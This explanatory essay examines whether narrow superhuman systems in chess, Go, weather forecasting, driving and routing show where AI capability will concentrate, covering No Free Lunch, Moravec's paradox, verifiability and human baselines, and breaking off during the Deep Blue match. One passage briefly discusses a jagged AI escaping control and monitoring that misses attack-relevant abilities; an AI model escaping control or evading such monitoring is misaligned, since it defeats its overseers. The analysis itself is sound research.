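# Narrow superhuman AI in games, weather forecasting and logistics as a guide to where AI capability will concentrate

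## What the claim says, and what "narrow" and "superhuman" mean

Stockfish, a free chess program, plays better than any person but can do nothing else. It cannot describe its plan in words, play draughts or check a bill. ChatGPT can attempt all of those and many other tasks with one underlying model. Engineers have built other specialised programs to play Go, forecast the weather, drive in mapped cities and route goods, and none of them can do another's job.

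Some researchers take such programs as a guide to where AI as a whole is going. They expect capability to concentrate, with AI far better than people in some domains and worse in others. They also expect the best system in each domain to be one built for it, and the dangers to be concentrated in the same way as the capability. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue for much of this view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. As one example, they point out that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. They conclude that people are specialists too, and that AI developers have no reason to treat human breadth as the target. Whether the rest of the view follows depends on exactly what it asserts, and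 it groups together several different claims.

### Specialised systems and general models

A specialised system, usually called narrow AI, is an AI system built and trained for one kind of task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the futurist Ray Kurzweil's use of the term "narrow AI". He meant programs that perform a specific function at human level or better, so "narrow" should not suggest weakness. A general model handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. Most prominent examples are large language models, neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text.

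European law places particular duties on the makers of general-purpose models, so it needs a sharper line between narrow and general. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. A model can meet both criteria and still be excluded if its abilities are too narrow, as when it is trained only to transcribe speech. A model trained only for chess or only for weather is also excluded, even at ten times the computing threshold.

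Protein research shows how unstable the line between narrow and general-purpose AI is. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and most writers cite it as an example of narrow AI. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred experts, lists the later AlphaFold 3 among general-purpose systems, on the grounds that people can adapt such models to related jobs such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small new ones. AlphaFold 3 would probably not qualify as general-purpose under the Commission's rule of thumb, because it does not generate language. The disagreement is over how different two jobs must be to count as different kinds of task.

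Fine-tuning also blurs the line between narrow and general systems. A company may train a general model further on, say, insurance claims. The result is better at claims than the original and can usually still write a poem. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model in its own right only if the extra training used more than a third of the original computing power. This threshold determines who carries the legal duties, but not whether success at claims handling is due to the general model or to the specialised training.

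If a language model passes a chess position to Stockfish and reports the move that comes back, the two together play superhuman chess, but the language model may play badly on its own. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, separate the model from the wider system of interfaces and tools around it. Anyone comparing general with specialised AI has to state which of these they measured.

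### A classification by performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known scheme for sorting AI systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scheme grades performance on one axis and breadth on the other. Above the lowest grade, it measures performance in percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English compares a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

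| Level | Human standard | Examples of narrow systems | Examples of general systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
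| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaZero (chess, Go and shogi), AlphaFold | None |

The two right-hand columns work differently. A narrow system is graded on the one thing it does, while a general system gets the grade it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. A general model could therefore outdo every living mathematician and remain at "Emerging" if it were poor at most other things. The general grade allows for this unevenness but doesn't show it. The scheme also rates what a system can do under good conditions. Morris and colleagues put DALL-E 2 at "Expert" but thought it might be only "Competent" for ordinary users, because most people could not write the instructions that brought out its best work.

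*Levels of AGI* describes its placement of example systems as approximate, and its 2023 entries for general systems are now dated. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described leading general models as matching or exceeding experts on standard tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, while still failing at some basic tasks.

The division into narrow and general has also drawn criticism. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces it with five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these depend on how many tasks a system has mastered and how diverse those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps the original table but adds a "broad" column between narrow and general, for systems that handle a diverse set of tasks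 across several domains. Either change would fit AlphaFold 3 better. The simple division works well enough for chess engines and chatbots, which sit near the two ends.

### Four separate claims

The unevenness claim is that AI will be far above human level in some domains and below it in others. It is the easiest of the four to accept. Even *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which is about how AI could come to surpass people at virtually everything, assumes that the first system to match a median person overall will already be superhuman at many tasks.

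The stronger, specialist claim is that the best performance in a domain will come from systems built for that domain. Goldfeder and colleagues, for example, think an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist system at either task.

A single general model can be uneven, which researchers call being jagged, so unevenness does not establish the specialist claim. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner gave the example of models from a year earlier that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice. These were general models, and one of them might even have been the best system available for the science questions. The specialist claim does not entail unevenness either. If developers built a superhuman specialist for every job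 that people do, AI as a whole would be above human level at all of them, and each system would still be narrow.

Goldfeder and colleagues make their claim harder to test by allowing that a general system might match the specialist if it specialised internally, for instance by routing each query to a separate part of the network. Read broadly, this qualification would let every win by a general model count as a win for specialisation. It seems better to go by what the developers built. If one model handles many kinds of task and beats a dedicated system at the task that system was built for, the specialist claim is wrong for that task, however the general model is organised inside.

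The persistence claim says that the gaps between strong and weak domains will last. A specialist's lead is not evidence for this, because a weak domain can catch up while the specialist stays ahead in its own. AlphaFold could remain the best protein folder for decades even if somebody builds a competent laundry robot next year. Toner argues that unevenness may well continue, but adds that this is compatible with AI eventually beating people at most or all things. She is concerned with the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. She also reports the contrary view that once AI can automate AI research, it can fix whatever it is still bad at. *The Shape of AI*, an essay in One Useful Thing by the business-school professor Ethan Mollick, gives a concrete reason to doubt that this will happen quickly. Language models do not permanently learn from new tasks, and if that problem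 is hard to solve, AI could become superhuman in many areas without ever fully overlapping with human work. Morris and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, expect jaggedness to endure but concede that it might be a passing phase. A persistence claim that gives no length of time is almost untestable, since a gap of eighteen months and a gap of thirty years would both satisfy it for a while.

The last claim, the risk-by-domain claim, is that the dangers of AI will be confined to the domains in which it is strong and that people can manage them there. Institutions already divide their work roughly this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and the European Commission treats "systemic risk" as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. This division of labour does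 not show that the risks themselves divide the same way.

Even if AI capability stays uneven, harm need not occur where it is strongest. A person who has seen a model excel at one task may trust it with another that it does poorly, and the harm then occurs in the weak domain. Morris and colleagues note that a very jagged system may need people to fill its gaps, which makes it less likely to escape control, but that great skill combined with little common sense can cause accidents. They also observe that planning a biological attack or carrying out a cyberattack rarely depends on one narrow skill, because it requires reasoning, coding and domain knowledge together. If that is right, monitoring only a system's strongest abilities could miss a danger that comes from a general rise in middling ones.

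### What "superhuman" is measured against

"Superhuman" means better than a stated human standard, and the word means little without one. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists four possible standards: the average person, the average expert, any individual, and all of humanity together. The *Levels of AGI* scheme uses "better than any individual", but plenty of other work does not.

Atari video games, for years a standard test for learning programs, show how much a claim of superhuman performance can depend on which humans are used for comparison. Researchers scored programs on a scale where random play earned 0% and a human baseline, set by a beginner, earned 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) placed the human world records on the same scale, and their median was about 4,400%. Rainbow, a prominent program of the period, had a median of 200%, well above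 the beginner but far below the world records.

It also matters which people AI is compared with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that a standard drawn from everyone on Earth would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so it would be easier for AI to meet than one drawn from healthy, educated adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing tests of general ability lack robust comparisons with people.

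Outcomes in chess, weather, driving and logistics can be scored without human judges. A forecast, for example, can be checked against the actual weather. In many other fields, programs are scored against human judgments, so a program loses points for disagreeing with them even when it is right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) contrasts such cases with two-player games, where defeating a legendary player readily demonstrates superiority. But each field compares its machines with different people.

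In chess and Go, "superhuman" means better than the world's best player playing without computer help, a much higher standard than in driving or logistics. The comparison covers only positions that arise in games between strong players.

In weather forecasting, the human standard is a professional forecaster using satellites, radar and physics-based models, which compute the future state of the atmosphere from physical equations. But researchers mostly compare the AI model with the physics-based model's raw output. That comparison omits what the forecaster adds, such as correcting a model's known faults, judging an unusual storm and deciding when to warn the public.

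Self-driving cars are usually compared with the average driver, measured by crashes per mile across all human driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) objects that this average includes drunk drivers, bad drivers and many older cars with no safety technology. According to published figures, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a person must supervise, is about 7 times safer than the average driver, but this falls to 1.7 times after adjusting for the older cars. Because a minority of dangerous drivers raises the average crash rate, a car could beat the average and still crash more often than a typical sober driver. On the *Levels of AGI* scale, a system that matches the median skilled adult is rated only "Competent". Morris and colleagues would expect a car that can drive itself anywhere to rank as "Exceptional" or "Superhuman", and they suggest comparing it with a person who has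 modern driver assistance.

Ride-hail drivers are another possible baseline. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes Cruise's comparison of its driverless cars with ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, which matches the city and the type of work. It also discusses a legal proposal to judge the car against an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver", though it is unclear how to measure that. Perhaps none of these baselines will persuade the public. Most people rate their own driving as above average, according to research that *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews, so they don't take "safer than the average driver" to mean safer than they are.

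In logistics, the standard is the planner or planning software that a firm already uses, which is the most practical standard and the least demanding. If the firm plans its routes badly, any new system will look good. The comparison also doesn't show how far either plan falls short of the best possible one, and it can miss the planner's informal work, such as knowing which customer will accept a late delivery.

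### Which evidence bears on which claim

Match results, forecast scores, crash records and field trials can show that a specialised system beats a stated standard in one domain. Combined with measurements of general models across many tasks, they can support the unevenness claim. They support the specialist claim only if a general model attempted the same task, so that claim depends mostly on direct comparisons of general and specialised systems, while theoretical arguments give reasons to expect one result or the other. Judging persistence requires repeated measurements over several generations of models, and the track record of past predictions about AI that were based on narrow systems. Stress tests are relevant to the risk-by-domain claim because a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions can be dangerous even in the domain where it is strong. Evidence on whether serious harms need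 one exceptional ability or several ordinary ones is also relevant to that claim.

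## Theoretical arguments for and against specialised systems

Goldfeder and colleagues offer the fullest theoretical case for the specialist claim. One of them is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who doubts that large language models alone can reach human-level AI. They want researchers to replace AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. This is their term for an AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would judge it by how fast it learns a new skill, regardless of how many it already has.

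The goal is slightly at odds with their call for specialisation, because an AI that could learn to beat people at anything would be a very general learner, even if it had mastered only a few tasks so far. The claim for specialists also requires that, after training, a system that has put all its computing power, data and memory into one task does that task better than a system that has spread them over many.

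### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues think human intelligence is less general than it looks. It looks general because an educated adult can do many things, and because humanity can train somebody for almost any job. They consider both reasons circular, since "almost any job" means almost any job that people can do. Evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and they are poor at much else. Some animals, for example, use echolocation far better than people can. This removes one reason to expect AI to be general, but it is weak evidence that specialised systems will outperform general ones. One person can drive, cook and fill in a tax return, and if that range counts as specialised, a large language model might too.

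Another argument for specialised systems is that resources are finite. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each, and each task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit. Goldfeder and colleagues see the same trade-off in ecology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the best combination for any one. They also see it in markets, where competition drives out firms that fall below the standard.

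A specialised system's advantage over a general one depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose a developer has 100 units of training to divide among ten tasks. If the tasks share nothing, each gets 10 units. If they share a lot, the developer might use 60 units on common knowledge and 4 on the peculiarities of each task, so that every task benefits from 64. A specialist trained on one task with all 100 units should still do better, but by a smaller margin. However, developers rarely have equal budgets. A company that sells one model for thousands of uses can afford far more training than a company that sells only weather forecasts, and with a large enough budget its general model could overtake the specialist.

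Training one neural network on several tasks can also make it worse at them. Every training example adjusts the same internal numbers, called parameters. If learning to fold laundry pushes a parameter up and learning to fold proteins pushes it down, the parameter ends up at a value that suits neither task. The tasks may also compete for limited space in the network. Researchers call the resulting loss in performance negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that joint training can help when tasks share structure, so experiments have to show whether it helps or hurts. They take the use of networks that route each query to a subset of their parameters as a sign that designers recognise the problem. Larger networks have more space, so competition for it should ease as models grow, but conflicting adjustments could persist.

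Their last argument concerns planning, or choosing a series of actions that will reach a goal, which is much of what people mean by "do anything". In the worst case planning is intractable, meaning that the computing time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no machine could finish. A specialised agent can avoid the worst cases because it has to handle only certain environments and goals. This is true, but narrowness is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding them. Finding the best routes for a fleet of delivery vans is a very narrow task but still intractable in the worst case. Planners get good routes anyway because they accept approximations and real cities are not worst cases, and a general model could do the same.

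Goldfeder and colleagues add an objection aimed at language models, which produce text one small piece at a time. LeCun has expressed it as a formula. If each piece has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that all n pieces are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% for 100 pieces and close to zero for 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. The second assumption fails when a model can test a program it has written and try again if the test fails, so the objection is strongest where a model gets no feedback on its work.

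They still want AI to do many things, but through specialised models that engineers combine into larger systems, similar to the AI services that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019. AlphaFold, their main example of a successful specialised model, shows that focus can produce a superb system, but not that focus was necessary, since nobody put comparable effort into a general model for the same task at the time.

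### The No Free Lunch theorem

The mathematical part of the case is the No Free Lunch theorem. The mathematician David Wolpert published the version for learning from examples in 1996. Take a finite set of inputs X, and consider every possible way of labelling each input true or false. A learner sees the correct labels for some of the inputs, the training set S, and has to predict the others. The theorem is that for every learner A,

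(1 / 2^|X|) × Σ accuracy(A, f) = 1/2,

where |X| is the number of inputs, the sum runs over all 2^|X| labellings f, and accuracy means the share of inputs outside S that A labels correctly. In words, every learner gets half of the unseen labels right on average, whether it is a modern neural network or a coin.

An example with three inputs shows why. If each input has one of two labels, there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of inputs 1 and 2 and predicts the label of input 3. One learner, "Repeat", predicts the same label as input 2, and another, "Reverse", predicts the opposite label.

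| Points 1, 2, 3 | "Repeat" predicts | "Reverse" predicts | Correct learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true | True | False | Repeat |
| True, true, false | True | False | Reverse |
| True, false, true | False | True | Reverse |
| True, false, false | False | True | Repeat |
| False, true, true | True | False | Repeat |
| False, true, false | True | False | Reverse |
| False, false, true | False | True | Reverse |
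| False, false, false | False | True | Repeat |

Each learner predicts the label at point 3 correctly for four of the eight possible labellings. No learner could do better, because any pair of labels at points 1 and 2 fits exactly two labellings, which differ at point 3, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other.

Now suppose the points are successive moments and the label changes at most once. This rules out "true, false, true" and "false, true, false". Of the remaining six labellings, "Repeat" is right on four and "Reverse" on two, so one mild assumption about the world makes the first learner twice as good as the second.

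Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against any definition of AGI that demands strong performance at every computable task, and to argue for specialised systems. The first argument works well, because no system can meet such a definition. The second is much weaker, because the theorem applies equally to specialists. Averaged over all labellings, a program designed for proteins also scores 50%. To do better, a learner must make assumptions that fit the problems it will meet, but these can be broad. The assumption that things usually change slowly is useful for forecasting rain, following a cyclist and tracking a parcel. The theorem does not establish how many real problems one set of assumptions can serve.

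Another version of the theorem involves no averaging over tasks. For every learner, there is some task that it does badly and another learner does perfectly. This sounds closer to the specialist claim, but the task may be one nobody will ever want done.

### What real problems have in common

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems share enough structure to make the theorem mostly irrelevant to them. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because the shortest program that prints them is about as long as the list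 itself.

Nearly all possible data resemble random coin tosses and can barely be compressed. At most one string in 512 can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, and Goldblum and colleagues prove that, given enough data, no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on random labels. When they used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets, however, the results were far shorter than random labels would allow.

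Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a network designed for one domain could learn in another. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed to recognise images. The networks learned from the tables even though the data lacked the spatial structure that their design relies on. The researchers also proved bounds on the networks' error that accounted for most of their performance. In a separate test, language models assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, even before training. The researchers conclude that neural networks are generally biased towards simple patterns, and that this bias suits many real problems.

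Protein folding is an example of a problem with hidden structure. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explains that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe, but real proteins fold within milliseconds. Hassabis infers that physics must guide the protein toward its final shape. He also conjectures that ordinary computers can efficiently learn any pattern found in nature. Nobody has proved this, but if it is true, it would explain why learning programs do so much better than the theorem's average.

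These results are strong evidence against using No Free Lunch to rule out general learners, but much weaker evidence against the specialist claim. An image network that learns something about airline delays has beaten chance, which is much easier than beating the best program for predicting them. A general learning method also need not produce a general model. AlphaZero used one method for chess, Go and shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Goldblum and colleagues also show that a program can try many specialised learners and keep whichever does best on held-back data, with little penalty. Such a program can handle many kinds of problem, but the learner it selects for each one may be a specialist.

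### LeCun and Hassabis on generality

In December 2025 LeCun made the argument about people more bluntly on a podcast. He called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" and said that people only seem general to themselves (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

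Universal intelligence means the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean something weaker, an architecture that could learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models come close to this, and compares them to the Turing machine, an idealised computer whose unlimited memory lets it carry out any computation. He also accepts that, in practice, No Free Lunch means a finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning.

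LeCun and Hassabis also disagreed about chess. LeCun said people are bad at it because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. Hassabis was more impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues respond that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is correct, but most possible problems are the theorem's random tables, which nobody needs solved. Hassabis's argument also fails to address the specialist claim. Almost any computer could learn almost anything with unlimited memory and time, but the claim is about which systems do best with limited resources. The two sides seem to disagree about how many useful problems one finite system can handle, which no definition can settle. Oriol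 Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, took a middle position in 2026. He said that the models' reasoning keeps getting more general but that they still cannot learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

### The bitter lesson and transfer between tasks

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published an essay called "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019. As Goldfeder and colleagues summarise it, methods that use growing computing power tend to outperform methods that rely on human knowledge of the domain. Critics of specialised AI often cite the essay because engineers have traditionally specialised programs by writing expert knowledge into them.

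Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but distinguish domain knowledge from domain focus. They argue that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but will still do better if they train it only on proteins. The distinction is sound. AlphaZero had almost no domain knowledge, since it started with little more than the rules of chess, but its training for chess was entirely on chess. AlphaFold is a less clear example. Hassabis's lecture describes how his team built evolutionary and physical constraints into the second version, so its success could be due to knowledge, focus or both.

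Specialised systems are also limited by the data available in their domain. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures, and determining just one by experiment can take years. Once a system has learned all it can from such a dataset, further progress may have to come from training on related tasks. Chess programs avoid this limit because they can generate new games for as long as they have computing power. Specialised systems should therefore have their most secure lead in domains where they can generate unlimited data, while general models should have their best chance where data are scarce and resemble data from other domains.

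*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, treats how far learning carries over from one domain to another as a central question. Narayanan wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Sayash Kapoor. That essay expects AI to transform the economy over decades. Narayanan thinks that systems must learn many jobs inside real organisations, which takes time. Cotra asked whether training on games, code and simulations might teach a model to learn so well that it needed little practice in the real world. Narayanan agreed that substantial transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. Such transfer would also count against the specialist claim, because a broadly trained model would then need only a little specialised training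 to catch up.

### Which domains suit AI

Some domains are easier for AI than others, whether the best system is specialised or general. The oldest rule for telling them apart is Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. His explanation was that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and people are not yet very good at it.

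Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, refines the explanation in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He points out that a skill's age alone doesn't make it hard for computers, since communication is an old skill and computers exchange information much faster than people do. Natural selection must also have strongly favoured improving the skill. The human genome is far too small to store what an adult brain has learned, so Erdil thinks evolution improved the brain's design and how it learns. Leading AI models already use more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and at least as much computation. So where people still do better, their brains must have better learning methods, and this is most likely for perception and movement.

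Erdil argues that people are about equally good at the skills that evolution optimised most, so a wide gap between an average person and the best suggests a skill that AI will master early. By this test, chess is easier for AI than speaking, and speaking is easier than controlling muscles. Erdil predicted that AI would master mathematical and scientific reasoning, software engineering and digital art before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons. General models' later results in mathematics fit his prediction.

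Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. He writes that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and that researchers notice only the tasks that seem interesting. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, and those that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to seem to confirm the paradox. He also recalls that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until about 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became good at recognising objects.

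His objection refutes the paradox as a law about all tasks. Erdil's version holds up better because he named particular jobs in advance, so his predictions can be checked against what happens. But the history of computer vision shows that AI's present weakness in a domain may not be permanent.

Narayanan suggests that the limit on AI reasoning may be a lack of verifiers. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn at once which moves worked, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and learn as quickly which were good. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, makes this its main principle, proposing that the ease of training AI for a task is proportional to how easily the answers can be verified. The best tasks are those where everyone can agree on which answers are good and a computer can check large numbers of them within seconds,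 with little noise. It also helps if the check can rank answers from worse to better. Sudoku meets these conditions, but devising a new diet doesn't, because anyone can invent one in a minute and it takes years to find out whether it works.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reaches nearly the same conclusion in *Verifiability* by asking how well an AI can practise a task. His criteria are that the AI can restart the task, attempt it many times and receive an automatic reward. He writes that older software automated what programmers could specify, whereas AI automates what they can verify. He and Wei therefore expect AI's abilities to be uneven, and furthest ahead on tasks whose results can be checked.

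Wei's evidence is less solid than his idea. He notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, which is the same selection problem Narayanan found in Moravec's paradox. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can explain any failure by saying the task was impossible.

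Verification supports the claim that capability will be uneven more than the claim about specialised systems, because developers can use a check to train a general model as well as a specialist. It also gives only limited support to the claim of persistence, because, as Wei points out, people can make a task easier to verify, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests for a program.

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis says he looks for problems with an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and either plentiful data or an accurate and efficient simulator. He then trains a model of the domain and uses it to guide a search toward the objective. The large search space is also a reason to expect superhuman results, because people can examine so few of the possibilities.

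Progress also depends on how much harm mistakes can cause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which mastered its games in hours, with driverless cars, which took more than two decades. Both improved through a loop of practice and better data, but safety limited how quickly engineers could expand each round of driving. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes the comparison in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay must come from how inefficiently current AI learns. That seems partly right, but a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The example therefore supports transfer from broad experience at least as strongly, which weakens the case for specialised systems in driving.

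Finally, Karpathy thinks capability also depends on economic value and on what AI companies choose to work on, according to notes on one of his talks (jc-aiwiki, *Andrej Karpathy — From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*). He gave the example of OpenAI's models, which reportedly became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the company added chess games to the training data. Some of a model's weak domains may be weak only because nobody has tried to improve them.

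### How much room there is above people

A domain can have all of these features and still leave little room for superhuman performance. Chess leaves a lot of room, as Elo ratings show. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Carlsen's record human rating as 2882 and puts the best programs above 3600. If these ratings were directly comparable, Carlsen would expect to score less than 2% of the points against such a program. The comparison is only rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other.

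Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real tasks are like this. In many domains, they write, some error is unavoidable because events are partly random, and people's error is already close to that minimum. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

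AI Futures Project accepts that limits exist but sees no reason for them to lie at the human level. It points out that the best human forecasting has kept improving. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the work that identified unusually accurate forecasters, and later researchers found better ways to combine many people's estimates. Anyone who had declared a limit earlier would have been wrong. It also notes that there is no reason evolution would have brought people exactly to the maximum.

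This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people have reached the limit exactly, but Narayanan and Kapoor need only the weaker claim that the remaining distance is small, and AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example. The structure of the task also matters, because slightly better moves in chess add up over a game to a nearly certain win, while a slightly better estimate of an election remains only slightly better. But a small advantage can be worth a great deal where people compete, as in financial trading, so a low ceiling on performance does not guarantee small effects.

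### Predictions for four domains

The table rates chess, global weather forecasting, city driving and parcel routing on the features that these writers propose. The ratings are rough judgements about the domains themselves, so later evidence about AI's performance can count for or against the theory.

| Feature | Chess | Global weather | City driving | Parcel routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear objective | High: win under fixed rules | High for temperature or wind; lower for useful warnings | Medium: avoid crashes, but also keep traffic moving | Medium: cut cost and lateness, but also suit drivers and customers |
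| Verifier | High: the rules decide | High: compare with later measurements | Medium: crashes are obvious, poor judgement less so | High for a route's length; medium for how it works on the street |
| Simulator or plentiful data | High: a perfect simulator | High: decades of records, but few extreme events | Medium: much footage, but other road users are hard to simulate | High for maps and orders; medium for daily disruptions |
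| Fast feedback | High: seconds | High on past records; days for new forecasts | Low: serious crashes are rare | High on a computer; a day on the road |
| Tolerable errors | High | High in training; low for storm warnings | Low | Medium: mostly delay and expense |
| Economic value | Low | High | High | High |
| Room above people | High | Medium: small measurement errors grow with time | Medium: large against an average driver, smaller against a careful one | Low against good software; medium against planning by hand |

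AI should outperform the best people by the widest margin in chess, despite the game's low economic value. DeepMind chose games because they were convenient for testing AI, so prestige and ease of research can motivate development in place of profit. In weather forecasting, average scores should improve quickly because developers can train and test models on old records instead of waiting for new weather. Forecasts of record-breaking storms should improve less because the records contain few examples. Driverless cars should improve slowly and at great expense, one place at a time. In parcel routing, AI should bring reliable but small savings over good existing software, and larger savings where people still plan by hand or where a simulation closely matches the day's work.

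The arguments about focus and transfer also imply that specialists should be hardest to beat in chess and weather forecasting, which have large supplies of data that look little like ordinary text or photographs. The same is true of routing as long as the problem consists of addresses, vehicles and times, but a general model might help with a customer's written instructions. Broad knowledge should help most in city driving, because a driver sometimes has to interpret a police officer's gestures or a handwritten road sign, and no collection of driving data will contain every such case.

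## Match results in chess and Go

Based on the features rated above, AI should beat the best people by the widest margin in chess. Matches are a good way to check this because both sides accept the rules in advance, anyone can replay the moves, and nobody has to judge who won. People do argue about whether the conditions were fair and how much a few games can prove.

The table gives three of the best-known matches. A TPU is a chip that Google designed for neural networks.

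| Match | Score | Time allowed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v Garry Kasparov, chess, 1997 | 3½–2½ (2 wins, 1 loss, 3 draws) | About 3 minutes a move | IBM supercomputer with about 500 chess chips |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol, Go, 2016 | 4–1 | 2 hours each, then three one-minute periods | Many machines, with 48 TPUs |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish 8, chess, 2017 | 64–36 (28 wins, 72 draws) | 1 minute a move | AlphaZero: 4 TPUs. Stockfish: 64 processor threads |

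### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov, the world champion, had beaten a slower version 4–2 in 1996, and most experts expected him to win the rematch. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who designed the machine, credit its victory to a complex evaluation of positions and a database of grandmaster games as well as to its chips.

In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat called the result a milestone but did not think it proved the machine better than the best person. They thought Kasparov played better chess but wasted his chances. He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. In the sixth, he apparently played two familiar opening moves in the wrong order, and he resigned after 19 moves. They also pointed out that IBM had paid for the match with the champion instead of qualifying by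 beating other grandmasters, some of whom might have given the machine more trouble.

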